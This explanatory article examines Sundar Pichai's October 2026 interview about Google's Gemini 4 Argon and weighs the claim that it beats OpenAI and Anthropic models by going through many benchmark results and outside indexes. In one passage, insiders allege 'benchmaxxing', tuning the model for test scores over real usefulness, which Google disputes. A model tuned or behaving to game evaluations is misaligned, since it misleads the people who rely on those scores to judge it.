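# Sundar Pichai's October 2026 interview on Gemini 4 Argon, its rivals and the compute shortage

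## The interview, the model and who made the claim

Gemini 4 Argon is a large language model that Google announced on 30 September 2026 and opened to paying customers two weeks later. Large language models are artificial intelligence programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software and do office work. Google calls its whole family of these models Gemini. Its two main competitors are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google is also a major investor in Anthropic.

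On Tuesday 20 October 2026, Big Technology, a newsletter and podcast about the technology industry, published an interview with Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The host, Alex Kantrowitz, had met him that week at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Kantrowitz wrote in his introduction that Gemini 4 Argon beats the latest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tests of coding, mathematics, science and knowledge work such as finance, law and tax, but Pichai described the model in milder terms.

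Much of the conversation was about other subjects. In a follow-up article, Big Technology listed the eight points it thought most newsworthy. Two were about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next. Pichai thought the end state of that process was still far off. Three were about compute (the chips, servers and power that AI models run on), which he described as short across the industry. The other three were about Google's work with Apple on Siri, a project to run data centres in space, and a plan for a single agent that can access Gmail, Search and Google's other services.

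### From Gemini 3.5 Pro to Argon

Argon took the place of Gemini 3.5 Pro, a model that Google never released. Google's previous top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, dated from February 2026. At I/O, its yearly developer conference, Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but didn't release it that month. Google made do with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer but lighter model, according to The Blaze's *Normal people want AI that lies less and protects more* (2026), and analysts began to ask whether Gemini was still a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date.

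Pichai rejected the idea that Google was slipping. In Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), his remarks to investors that July, he said that Gemini 3.5 Pro was "currently in testing". He added that the company had begun its most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4. (Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk data.)

By then senior people had begun to leave. Noam Shazeer, a top AI engineer, went to OpenAI in June, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, went to Anthropic. On 5 August Alphabet announced new leadership at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of the lab to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, took over its operations, including the development of Gemini. Jeff Dean, an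 engineer at Google for nearly three decades, was also leaving. Alphabet's shares closed 4 per cent down that day, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Hassabis said the move would free his time for long-term strategy and science. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, set it against the model delays and departures, and both explanations may be true.

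On Wednesday 30 September, Google announced Argon and abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro. A spokesperson said in The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* that the new model was larger than the earlier Pro models. Google gave no date for a public release, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) said in *Gemini 4 Argon* only that the model was "rolling out soon". The first users were Google's staff and selected cybersecurity partners in Google's Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders a version of Argon without its guardrails on cyber work. Google was also taking part in a voluntary scheme that gives the Trump administration access to models before their release.

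Google released Argon more widely on 13 October. Developers and businesses could pay to use it through Google's tools for building AI applications, CNA reported, and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app and in the AI Mode of Google Search. Only Ultra subscribers got it in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. When Pichai spoke to Kantrowitz, paying customers had had the model for about a week, and most of the published evidence on its quality came from Google.

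That evidence included Google's comparison of Argon's test results with those of three competitors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Argon did better on several tests and trailed on others, including two of the four coding tests in the September release.

### How companies test models

When people say that one model beats another, they usually mean that it got better test scores, and those scores depend on the tester's choices as well as on the model.

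A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Suppose a tester collects 200 faults from real software projects, each with an automatic check that passes only once the fault is gone. A model that repairs 120 of them scores 60 per cent, and a rival that repairs 124 scores 62 per cent. The rival "beats" the first model on this benchmark, but you can't tell from the scores alone whether four faults amount to a real difference, or whether these 200 resemble the work a customer has in mind.

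A language model only produces output and cannot open a file or run a program on its own. During a test, the software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, instructions, time limits and retries. One harness might let the model run the project's checks, read the error message and try again, while another allows only one attempt. The same model may well fix more bugs with the first harness.

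Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model may reason before it answers, and companies often label the upper levels high or max. Asked about the tax due on the sale of a house, a model at a low setting may reply almost at once. At the highest setting, it may calculate the tax in two ways and check for an exemption it missed. More effort takes longer and costs more, but it tends to help on hard problems, so a comparison between one model at max and another at high can mislead readers who overlook the labels.

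Providers bill by the token, the unit of text that models read and write. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word memo is roughly 1,000 tokens. CNA gave Argon's starting price at launch as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with both rates set to double after 30 November. At the launch price, reading a 75,000-word book cost about 20 cents and writing the memo about one cent, plus the cost of any tokens the model used for thinking.

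An agentic task is one in which the model takes many steps with tools instead of giving one answer, such as going through forty contracts, finding those that expire this year and drafting a letter to each supplier. This is close to what Google meant by "deep work" when it advertised Argon for coding, finance, law, cybersecurity and science. Small error rates compound over many steps unless the model can notice and repair its mistakes, which depends partly on the harness. Without such repairs, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 independent steps correctly only about 37 per cent of the time.

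### What Kantrowitz said and what Pichai said

Kantrowitz said twice that Argon beats OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He called them the "latest public models" in the introduction but dropped the word "latest" in his first question to Pichai. He did not name a benchmark, a competing model or a margin either time. The word "public" excludes any models the two companies had built but not yet released. In the same sentence as the first claim, he also said that Argon had put Google's AI back "among the world's best", a looser description than first place.

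The interviewer then said the conventional wisdom was that Google had given up on the frontier to concentrate on fast, good-enough models for its products, and asked Pichai whether that was wrong. "Very wrong," Pichai answered. Without the question, the reply can look like an endorsement of everything the interviewer had said before it, but it was about Google's ambition. Pichai neither disputed nor repeated the earlier remark about benchmarks.

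Kantrowitz said Meta had built its agent Muse with good models rather than the best ones, and that Google could do the same for Maps, Gmail and Search. Pichai replied that a company at the frontier sees new capabilities earlier than others and can prepare for them, that some of Google's cloud customers want a frontier model, and that the best models will be better at developing their successors. He conceded that frontier models tend to be slower and more expensive, and that a company can build very good products without them. His reasons explain why Google wanted to be at the front, but they don't establish whether Argon had got there first.

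Pichai called Argon "one of the really good frontier models" for agentic work, knowledge work, coding and creative tasks. This puts Argon in a leading group without ranking it within that group. He added, unprompted, that some areas needed improvement. When Kantrowitz asked which, he named coding, where he said Google knew of "pockets" in which it had to do better. Coding is also first on Kantrowitz's list of fields where Argon wins.

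Pichai also said that Argon was an improvement in every respect "if you just look even two months back", which is harder to interpret. At most, he meant that it surpassed every model any company offered in August, but he may have meant only Google's own earlier models. Either way, he was comparing Argon with past models, not with the ones customers could choose between in October.

Nearly all the evidence Pichai offered also compared Google with its own past. He said customers had used almost 25 trillion tokens on Argon in the first 72 hours, about three times the figure for Gemini 3.0. That is about 5.8 billion tokens a minute, or about a quarter of the 22 billion a minute that Google reported in July for all the models it offers to developers. Such heavy use shows demand, but demand at launch also reflects a temporary low price, curiosity after months of delay, and a place inside products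 that people already have open. It therefore settles less than *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) claims, which is that usage on this scale settles the argument before any benchmark chart does. Pichai's other evidence came from Google's own engineers. He said Argon could solve problems that earlier Google models could not, and in remarks that appear in Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, he cited a one-third fall in code rollbacks, in which engineers restore an earlier version of a program after a change has caused trouble.

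Pichai made one stronger claim, that Argon "is state of the art" on benchmarks of embodied reasoning, which bear on robotics. That means it has the best results anyone has achieved on them. He credited Google's work on world models, which are AI systems that simulate physical surroundings. But robotics is not one of the four fields Kantrowitz listed, so a lead there would not support Kantrowitz's sentence.

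Pichai seems to have made no stronger claim later in the conversation. 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a long account for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, follows the interview through compute and safety to data centres in space and reports no claim by Pichai that Argon had beaten a competitor. None of the eight points in Big Technology's follow-up is such a claim either, though a boast at OpenAI's expense would have been an obvious choice. Outside robotics, then, Pichai said that Argon was in the leading group, and the claim that it had won came from his interviewer.

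### Three views of Argon

Kantrowitz expressed one view of the model, that it had moved ahead of its rivals. The main support for this view is Google's own table of results.

Others hold that Argon only matched its rivals. Google's spokesperson said roughly this on the day of the announcement, in a statement that The Korea Times carried. It called Argon "comparable" to models like Astra and Opus on key coding and cybersecurity benchmarks. Pichai's wording three weeks later is closer to this than to a claim that Argon beat its rivals.

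The least favourable view of Argon came from inside Google. Some employees who had used the model told Bloomberg that it did well on benchmarks but disappointed in real work, according to Beatrice Nolan's summary in Oreskovic's *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (2026), an edition of Fortune's technology newsletter. They said it struggled with some coding tasks, especially user interface design, and thought a model of its size might be expensive to run. Two insiders saw signs of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model for test scores over practical usefulness. Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to say that Argon underperforms at coding.

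## The case that Argon beat its rivals

Google made a stronger claim for Argon than Pichai did. On 13 October, a week before the Pichai interview came out, Koray Kavukcuoglu wrote that the model's depth and precision lead it to "outperform other frontier models on benchmarks across domains" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Google takes aim in frontier AI race*). His evidence was Google's table comparing Argon with Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

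Argon had the best score on 13 of the 19 rows in Google's table, shared the best score on one, and trailed at least one rival on the other five, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit written by an AI model. HK01's *Gemini 4 Argon｜輸出百萬Token半價腰斬對手 跑分屠榜深度解釋* counted 18 tests but the same 13 wins and one tie. Google's post names competitors only in the image of the table.

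Argon came first in 13 of the 19 rows, while four equally good models would each win about five by luck. But Google chose the rows, and the total doesn't show whether Argon won in the four fields that Kantrowitz named.

Google DeepMind's web page for the Gemini 4 models lists most of the scores, in a later version of the table that adds a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Newspapers reported some of the original figures in September and October, and these match the later table for FrontierSWE, AutomationBench, GraphWalks and CWE-bench.

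### Coding

Argon led on two of the four coding tests, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet*. Google gave most prominence to its win on DeepSWE v1.1, a collection of long and complex software-engineering tasks. Argon scored 77.9 per cent, which Google called a new record in its announcement, published in InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). HK01 reported scores of 74.2 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 74.1 per cent for Astra.

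Suppose, as an example of this kind of task, that users of a free program for copying files between computers want to be able to resume a transfer after a restart. The model receives the program's code, perhaps several hundred files, and a short description of the new feature. It has to find the code that handles transfers, decide where to store a record of progress, write the change and adjust everything that depends on it. While working, it can run the program and try again if the program crashes.

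When the model stops, the harness runs checks on the altered program. One check might interrupt a transfer halfway, restart the program and compare the finished copy with the original file. Others would test whether ordinary transfers still work. Under the all-or-nothing scoring common in coding tests, the model gets credit only if every check passes, so it fails the task if the new feature works but files with accented names no longer arrive. By that measure, Argon solved about 78 tasks in 100 and its two closest rivals about 74. Argon therefore failed about one-seventh fewer tasks than Opus 5.5.

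Older models' scores make that lead harder to interpret. Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* reports that, on the same version of DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5 scored 74.0 per cent, Google's own Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 72.7. With Astra and Opus 5.5, that puts five models from three companies within 1.5 points of each other, and Argon is 3.7 points above the best of them. Google's supporters could fairly say that Argon pulled ahead of a group of models whose scores had stopped improving. However, 3.8 Flash is a light model, and a test on which it almost equals OpenAI's flagship is probably poor at separating the strongest models from the rest.

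Argon came last of the four models on FrontierSWE v2, which HK01 describes as a test of repairs to complex, low-level software architecture. Astra scored 65.5 per cent, Opus 5.5 62.3, Fable 5.1 56.3 and Argon 55.0. Launch coverage such as ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも* mentioned only the loss to Astra, which could make readers think Argon came second. Argon trailed Astra by 10.5 points, nearly three times its lead on DeepSWE.

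Argon's other loss in coding was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which comes from the Laude Institute, Stanford University and open-source contributors, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The model works in a terminal, a window that accepts typed commands instead of mouse clicks. It might have to build an old program from its source code, repair a badly configured server or recover data from a damaged file. An automatic check then inspects the state of the machine, so the model gets no credit for explaining how to fix a server if the server is still down.

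Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reported that Opus 5.5 won this test with 66.4 per cent, nine points ahead of Argon. Google DeepMind's later table replaces these figures with results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The scores in that table are much closer, but Argon still trails two of its rivals: Opus 5.5 scored 59.6 per cent, Astra 59.1, Argon 57.1 and Fable 5.1 52.0.

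Google also cited Argon's work on the company's own software. Argon was helping to move projects of more than 800,000 lines from C and C++ to Rust, a newer programming language that prevents many common memory errors. It also rewrote 32,000 lines of a video decoder, and the new version ran 2.7 times as fast as an earlier one by human programmers while producing identical images, according to HK01. Google's Chrome team used Argon to separate the browser's core page-handling code from a folder of about six million lines and finished months of work in weeks, Hindustan Times reported.

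These jobs are larger than most benchmark tasks and closer to what a customer would pay for. They are good evidence that Argon can do serious engineering, but not that it is better at it than Astra or Claude, because Google gave no results for those models on the same jobs.

### Knowledge work

Google's case is much stronger in knowledge work. Its clearest win was on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows from Zapier, which sells software that connects office applications. For example, a customer might write that she has moved and wants to double her order. The model would have to find her record, change the address, check whether the larger order earns a discount, issue a new invoice and notify the warehouse. The score depends on whether the right data end up in the right places, so a model that writes the customer a good reply but sends the invoice to her old address fails.

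Argon scored 51.3 per cent on AutomationBench, compared with 42.5 per cent for Opus 5.5, 41.4 for Astra and 31.4 for Fable 5.1. It completed about six tasks for every five that Opus 5.5 completed, a bigger lead than it had on DeepSWE. Argon still failed almost half the tasks, so a business could not have left such work to it unchecked.

Argon's relative lead was even larger on the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Argon scored 19.6 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 5.4 per cent for Astra, according to HK01. All three scores are low, though, and even Argon failed about four out of five tasks.

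Google's main claim about knowledge work was that Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, an outside ranking that covers finance, law, tax and coding. Digital Trends concluded that Argon "overwhelmingly" beat Astra and Fable 5.1 on knowledge work, and the AutomationBench and Harvey scores support that conclusion.

Astra beat Argon in one result in Google's later table, Vending-Bench 2. In this test, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers. Its score is the money in the bank at the end. Astra finished with $15,515, 13 per cent more than Argon's $13,718. The two Claude models were far behind Argon, with $9,235 for Opus 5.5 and $5,422 for Fable 5.1. One explanation is that AutomationBench rewards getting a defined procedure right, whereas Vending-Bench 2 rewards good judgement over many decisions that affect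 each other.

Several customers praised Argon's office work on Google DeepMind's page, but few compared it with a competitor. Box, which stores and manages companies' documents, reported a 14 per cent improvement in accuracy over Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro. LexisNexis, the legal publisher, found "strong performance" in preliminary tests of drafting and analysis. Kepler, which works on financial analysis, came closest to a ranking. It said Gemini 4 matched its analysts' reference models on more than 99 per cent of figures and was at the frontier in a majority of tasks on its most complex workflows. Google chose these statements to advertise the model, yet most of them are closer to Pichai's milder description than to a claim that Argon beat its rivals.

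### Mathematics and science

Kantrowitz listed mathematics and science as separate wins for Argon. Google DeepMind's table puts them in one category with two tests, and Argon won the mathematical test but lost the scientific one. Digital Trends described the tally as similar to the one for coding, where Argon led on half the tests.

The mathematical test is RiemannBench, a set of research-level problems. The scores were 76.0 per cent for Argon, 72.0 for Astra, 69.6 for Opus 5.5 and 65.6 for Fable 5.1. All four are multiples of 0.8, as they would be if each model had tried each of 25 problems five times. If so, Argon's lead over Astra is equivalent to one problem in 25.

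Argon's four-point lead on RiemannBench is evidence in Google's favour, but one test is not enough to show that Argon is better than Astra at mathematics. When OpenAI announced Astra, it reported a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a well-known collection of mathematics problems. No competitor can improve much on that score. OpenAI also said Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

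Google had its own example from applied mathematics. According to Business Today, Argon helped to optimise algorithms for quantum computers, and in one case cut the resources needed by 40 per cent compared with a published baseline. This result does not show how Argon compares with Astra on the same problem.

Terminal-Bench-Science applies Terminal-Bench's methods to scientific computing. Using only typed commands, a model might have to clean a set of raw measurements, fit a statistical model to them or repair a simulation that gives impossible results. Google DeepMind's table again uses figures from Artificial Analysis. The scores were 63.3 per cent for Astra, 59.0 for Opus 5.5, 52.9 for Argon and 43.3 for Fable 5.1. Argon was more than ten points behind Astra, about as far as on FrontierSWE. Since Argon also trailed on Terminal-Bench 4.0, its lower score may be due partly to the long command-line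 work and only partly to the science.

Google's other scientific evidence is more favorable. Hindustan Times reported that Argon helped make xTB, a widely used free program for quantum chemistry, run 2.3 times as fast. Researchers use xTB to predict the shapes of molecules and to screen large numbers of possible drugs and materials, so a faster version saves them a lot of computing time. But speeding up a program is largely a coding achievement. One customer on Google DeepMind's page tested Gemini 4 on scientific tasks, including ranking the clinical risk of two drugs, and placed it "at the frontier across most tasks", which again puts it among the leading models but not necessarily ahead of them.

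### Long texts, images, security and computer use

Argon got one of its best results on long texts, a topic Kantrowitz didn't mention. In GraphWalks, the model reads a very long list of connections between points, such as "A leads to F", and has to name all the points a certain number of steps from a given start. The connections it needs are scattered through the whole text, so finding one relevant passage isn't enough.

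The score, called F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it found. Suppose there are ten correct points and the model lists eight, of which six are correct. Then 75 per cent of its answers are right and it has found 60 per cent of the correct points, which gives an F1 of about 67 per cent. A model can't get a high score by listing every point in the text or by listing only the one most likely to be correct.

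On GraphWalks texts of 256,000 to one million tokens, or roughly 190,000 to 750,000 words, Argon scored 84.2 per cent, Astra 71.8, Opus 5.5 66.8 and Fable 5.1 65.0. Hindustan Times reported a second set of scores, presumably for shorter texts, in which Argon had 99.7 per cent and Astra 98.7. So Argon's advantage over Astra seems to appear mainly in extremely long texts. A lawyer would hardly notice it with a few contracts but might with the complete files of a large lawsuit.

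Google also raised Argon's limit on a single response from 64,000 tokens to one million, which it called the highest in the industry. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Kavukcuoglu said the extra room lets the model reason at greater length and solve hard problems in a single run. This is a difference in what the product can do, regardless of its test scores.

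Argon also won both visual tests in Google DeepMind's table. According to Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Chartography tests whether a model can read the specialised charts that professionals rely on, such as survival curves in medicine and candlestick charts in finance. Argon scored 71.6 per cent, barely ahead of Astra (71.0) and further ahead of Opus 5.5 (66.3) and Fable 5.1 (46.2). In Blueprint-Bench 2, a model works out a home's floor plan from photographs and is scored on how similar its plan is to the real one. Argon scored 54.4 per cent, ahead of Opus 5.5 (51.2), Astra (49.7) and Fable 5.1 (41.9).

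Argon's one tie was in cyber defence, where it shared first place on CWE-bench, a test of how well a model repairs security flaws in software. Argon scored 68 per cent, as did Astra and Grok 4.7, the model from Elon Musk's AI company. Opus 5.5 scored 67 and Fable 5.1 scored 58. Google accurately reported the result as a tie. Its later table includes two more security tests, and Astra was slightly ahead of Argon on both, by 42.4 to 42.0 per cent on ExploitGym and by 85.4 to 83.4 on SEC-bench Pro.

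Argon was clearly weak at computer use. In OSWorld-2.1, a model operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The tasks are long, and OpenAI said Astra needed about 40 minutes for each one on the previous version, OSWorld 2.0. On the tasks that need no internet connection, Google DeepMind reports scores of 87.2 per cent for Opus 5.5, 80.9 for Astra, 76.8 for Fable 5.1 and 74.7 for Argon. Argon therefore came last of the four, as it did in FrontierSWE, although Hindustan Times wrote that it seemed to be leading consistently in computer tasks and agentic coding.

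### Where "beats" holds on Google's numbers

The table below gives the main scores in per cent, except for Vending-Bench 2, which is in dollars. Scores for the two Terminal-Bench tests are the later ones from Artificial Analysis. A dash marks a score that launch coverage left out.

| Field | Test | Argon | Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | DeepSWE v1.1 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 74.2 | – |
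| Coding | FrontierSWE v2 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 62.3 | 56.3 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 59.6 | 52.0 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench | 51.3 | 41.4 | 42.5 | 31.4 |
| Knowledge work | Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6 | 5.4 | – | 6.7 |
| Knowledge work | Vending-Bench 2 | $13,718 | $15,515 | $9,235 | $5,422 |
| Mathematics | RiemannBench | 76.0 | 72.0 | 69.6 | 65.6 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 52.9 | 63.3 | 59.0 | 43.3 |
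| Long texts | GraphWalks, 256,000 to 1 million tokens | 84.2 | 71.8 | 66.8 | 65.0 |
| Images | Chartography | 71.6 | 71.0 | 66.3 | 46.2 |
| Images | Blueprint-Bench 2 | 54.4 | 49.7 | 51.2 | 41.9 |
| Cyber defence | CWE-bench | 68.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 58.0 |
| Computer use | OSWorld-2.1 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 87.2 | 76.8 |

Argon scored higher than Fable 5.1 on every test for which both have a score, except FrontierSWE and OSWorld. Against Astra, it won seven of these 13 tests, tied one and lost five. A claim that Argon had beaten Fable 5.1 would be well supported, but Kantrowitz's claim also covered OpenAI's models.

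The case also depends on the choice of tests. Google DeepMind's later table gives Argon a score in 16 rows. Argon leads the same three rivals in five, ties in one and trails at least one rival in ten. It did no worse on the tests that appear in both tables, and its FrontierSWE and AutomationBench scores are identical. But Google had dropped some tests, including DeepSWE, and Argon did less well in newer versions of the two general rankings. The 13 wins in the original table are therefore weak evidence of a general lead.

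Argon beat its rivals on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, but it lost to both Astra and Opus 5.5 on FrontierSWE and Terminal-Bench. Its losing margin on FrontierSWE was much larger than its winning margin on DeepSWE. These results fit Pichai's remark that coding was where Google had to do better.

Kantrowitz was closest to right about knowledge work. Argon beat all three rivals by a wide margin on AutomationBench and was far ahead of Astra and Fable 5.1 on Harvey's legal tasks. But Astra did better in the vending business, which is a reason to limit the claim to well-defined office and legal work.

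The word is literally correct for mathematics, since Argon had the highest score on RiemannBench, but its lead was small and Astra was already close to the maximum score on FrontierMath. It is wrong for science according to Google's own table, in which Astra and Opus 5.5 both scored higher than Argon.

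## The case that Argon only drew level

A Google spokesperson called Argon "comparable" to Astra and Opus in coding and cybersecurity. Companies rarely undersell a new flagship, so this description is stronger evidence than a boast would be, and it is consistent with Google's mixed results in those two fields. But the comparison didn't cover finance, law or tax, where Google had some of its best results.

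Google also had less need than before to claim first place. The Korea Times reported that, in the months before the launch, Google had moved from advertising Gemini's cutting-edge abilities to advertising its low cost. A company that competes on price only needs a model about as good as its rivals'. Several outside organisations have published results showing how close Argon came.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

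Artificial Analysis, the independent testing company, combines ten tests into a single score out of 100, the Intelligence Index. The score is a weighted average, so a test with a weight of 15 per cent matters three times as much as one with a weight of 5. Artificial Analysis used these weights in September 2026:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files | 15 |
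| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks from 44 occupations | 10 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office procedures across several applications | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a computer by typed commands | 10 |
| SciCode | Programs for scientific problems | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions: 10 for right answers, 5 for avoiding wrong ones | 15 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 10 |
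| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions of knowledge and reasoning | 10 |
| CritPt | Research problems in physics | 10 |

Most of these tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA produce Elo ratings, as used in chess. Other language models judge which of two models did better work on the same task, and the winner's rating rises. To turn a rating into a score, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Argon's rating of 1,494 on AA-Briefcase therefore becomes 0.497, or 49.7 out of 100, and adds about 7.5 points to its total.

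Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts and scoring rules. It also keeps the questions or answers private for tests that make up 45 per cent of the index, which makes it harder for developers to tune models for those tests.

On 30 September, Artificial Analysis gave Argon a score of 53, the same as Astra and one point more than GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model. It concluded that Google was again one of the top three laboratories. Argon scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Google had caught up considerably in seven months.

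Argon had caught up with OpenAI's models on the index but not with Anthropic's, which the announcement left out of its comparison. Two Claude models were ahead of Argon that day. Opus 5.5 had 58 points on the same version of the index, five more than Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model that Anthropic had launched two days before, had 56, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable 5.1 had scored 53 earlier in September.

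Argon ranked eighth of 223 entries in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. The seven entries ahead of it may represent fewer than seven models, because Artificial Analysis tests some models at several levels of reasoning effort and appears to list each level separately.

Argon and Astra reached 53 on the index in different ways. On AutomationBench-AA, Argon scored 78 per cent and Astra 68.5, a lead that adds about half a point to Argon's index score. This version of the test gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, but no credit for a task if the model breaks a rule, such as by changing a record it should have left alone. Argon came first, seven points ahead of Sonnet 5.5, on 657 tasks that Zapier and Artificial Analysis keep private, so a test that Google didn't run confirmed its clearest win.

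Argon gained another half-point over Astra on AA-Omniscience and lost about 0.2 on Terminal-Bench. It was roughly 0.8 points ahead across these three tests, but the two models' totals round to the same number, so Astra probably did slightly better on the other seven tests combined.

The results on AA-Briefcase were also uneven. Argon's work met 65 per cent of the detailed requirements, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded. But its rating for presentation was only 1,308, compared with 1,576 for the quality of its analysis. A manager might find the right figures in such a report but still have to tidy it up before sending it to a client.

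Google's supporters can fairly object that the index leaves out some of Argon's best results. It consists mainly of English text, and Artificial Analysis reports visual reasoning separately, so Argon's wins on charts and floor plans don't count. AA-LCR, the test of reasoning over long texts, counts for only 5 per cent. But a different choice of tests could also have hurt Argon. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the mix in late October, Argon fell seven points behind Astra.

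### The Vals Index

Vals AI's *Vals Index*, the outside ranking that Google advertised, weights finance, coding, law and tax by their share of the American economy.

Suppose there were only two sectors and finance was three times as large as tax. A model that scored 70 per cent in finance and 50 in tax would get 65 overall. A model with those scores reversed would get 55, though a simple average would give both 60. The weighting makes sense for someone who wants to know how much economically important work a model can do, but a tax adviser would learn more from the tax results alone.

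Argon scored 68.90 per cent at its October release, compared with 66.97 for Opus 5.5 and 63.13 for Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*. Its closest competitor, Sonnet 5.5, scored 67.04 but wasn't in Google's table. The Stochastic Parrot pointed out that Argon's real margin was therefore 1.9 points. The omission made almost no difference, since the table included Opus 5.5, which scored nearly the same as Sonnet 5.5.

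The Vals result is the best outside evidence that Argon did more than draw level. Argon came first in a broad ranking that Google didn't design, in the fields Kantrowitz counted as knowledge work, and was almost six points ahead of Astra. People who think Argon only caught up can answer that its lead over Anthropic was small and that the ranking covers a narrow range of work.

Argon was five points behind Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index but two points ahead on the Vals Index, probably in large part because the indexes tested different things. The Intelligence Index gave 20 per cent of its weight to scientific reasoning and 15 per cent to factual knowledge, while the Vals Index covered only professional work and software. Both rankings could be right if Argon was better than Opus at office procedures but weaker at science.

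### Surge AI's leaderboards

Surge AI, the company behind the chart-reading test Chartography, publishes its own results for that test and many others in *Benchmarks*. Argon has the same narrow lead over Astra on Chartography there that Google reported. It is also almost level with Astra on ComplexConstraints, which tests whether a model can follow instructions that depend on one another. For example, a model might be told to write to every supplier in Spanish, unless the supplier is in Brazil, and to add a discount only if the order exceeds a certain sum.

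Argon has a large lead on GDP.xlsx, a test in which models answer questions about professional spreadsheets, such as a company's financial model. An answer may depend on figures from several sheets. Argon scored 38.3 per cent, eight points more than Opus 5.5 and 15 more than Astra.

Its results are much worse on Surge's tests of long jobs. The table shows seven of the leaderboards from November, with scores in per cent. A dash means Surge did not list the model.

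| Test | Argon | Astra | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP.xlsx (spreadsheets) | 38.3 | 22.9 | 30.3 | 29.1 | 23.1 |
| ComplexConstraints (instructions) | 70.3 | 70.8 | – | 67.2 | – |
| HANDBOOK.md (company rules) | 36.6 | – | 52.3 | 47.7 | 47.1 |
| DAYJOB: Finance | 30.5 | 37.3 | 42.5 | 40.5 | 36.5 |
| DAYJOB: Healthcare | 23.6 | 28.4 | 48.3 | 34.0 | 31.2 |
| DAYJOB: Tax | 3.2 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
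| sudo L7 (software design) | 16.1 | 31.1 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 32.2 |

In the tax test, for example, Surge gives the models 50 professional assignments, with 1,789 files in total, on subjects such as partnerships, estates and international taxation. The model has to search a client's records, notice problems the client may have missed and produce the finished work. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95 per cent of the scoring criteria. Every model fails most of the time, but the three Claude models pass about three times as often as Argon.

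In sudo L7, a software test with 60 tasks, the model has to choose a design for an unfamiliar system, spot hidden risks and recognise when working code should not be released. Argon scored about half as high as Astra and a third as high as Sonnet 5.5. The gap is wider than in any coding test that Google published.

Finance and tax are also two of the four sectors in the Vals Index, which Argon led. But Surge's tasks seem to leave more for the model to work out. The healthcare test, for example, deliberately omits exact instructions. Argon may be very good at carrying out a defined task and less good at deciding what the task should be, though none of these tests isolates that difference.

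Surge's mathematics leaderboard also weakens the evidence for one of Google's wins. In Google's table, Argon came first on RiemannBench with 76.0 per cent. Surge, which owns the test, does not list Argon, but all six models it does list scored at least 76.8, including Astra with 81.6 and Opus 5.5 with 80.0. A different harness or a later run may account for the higher scores.

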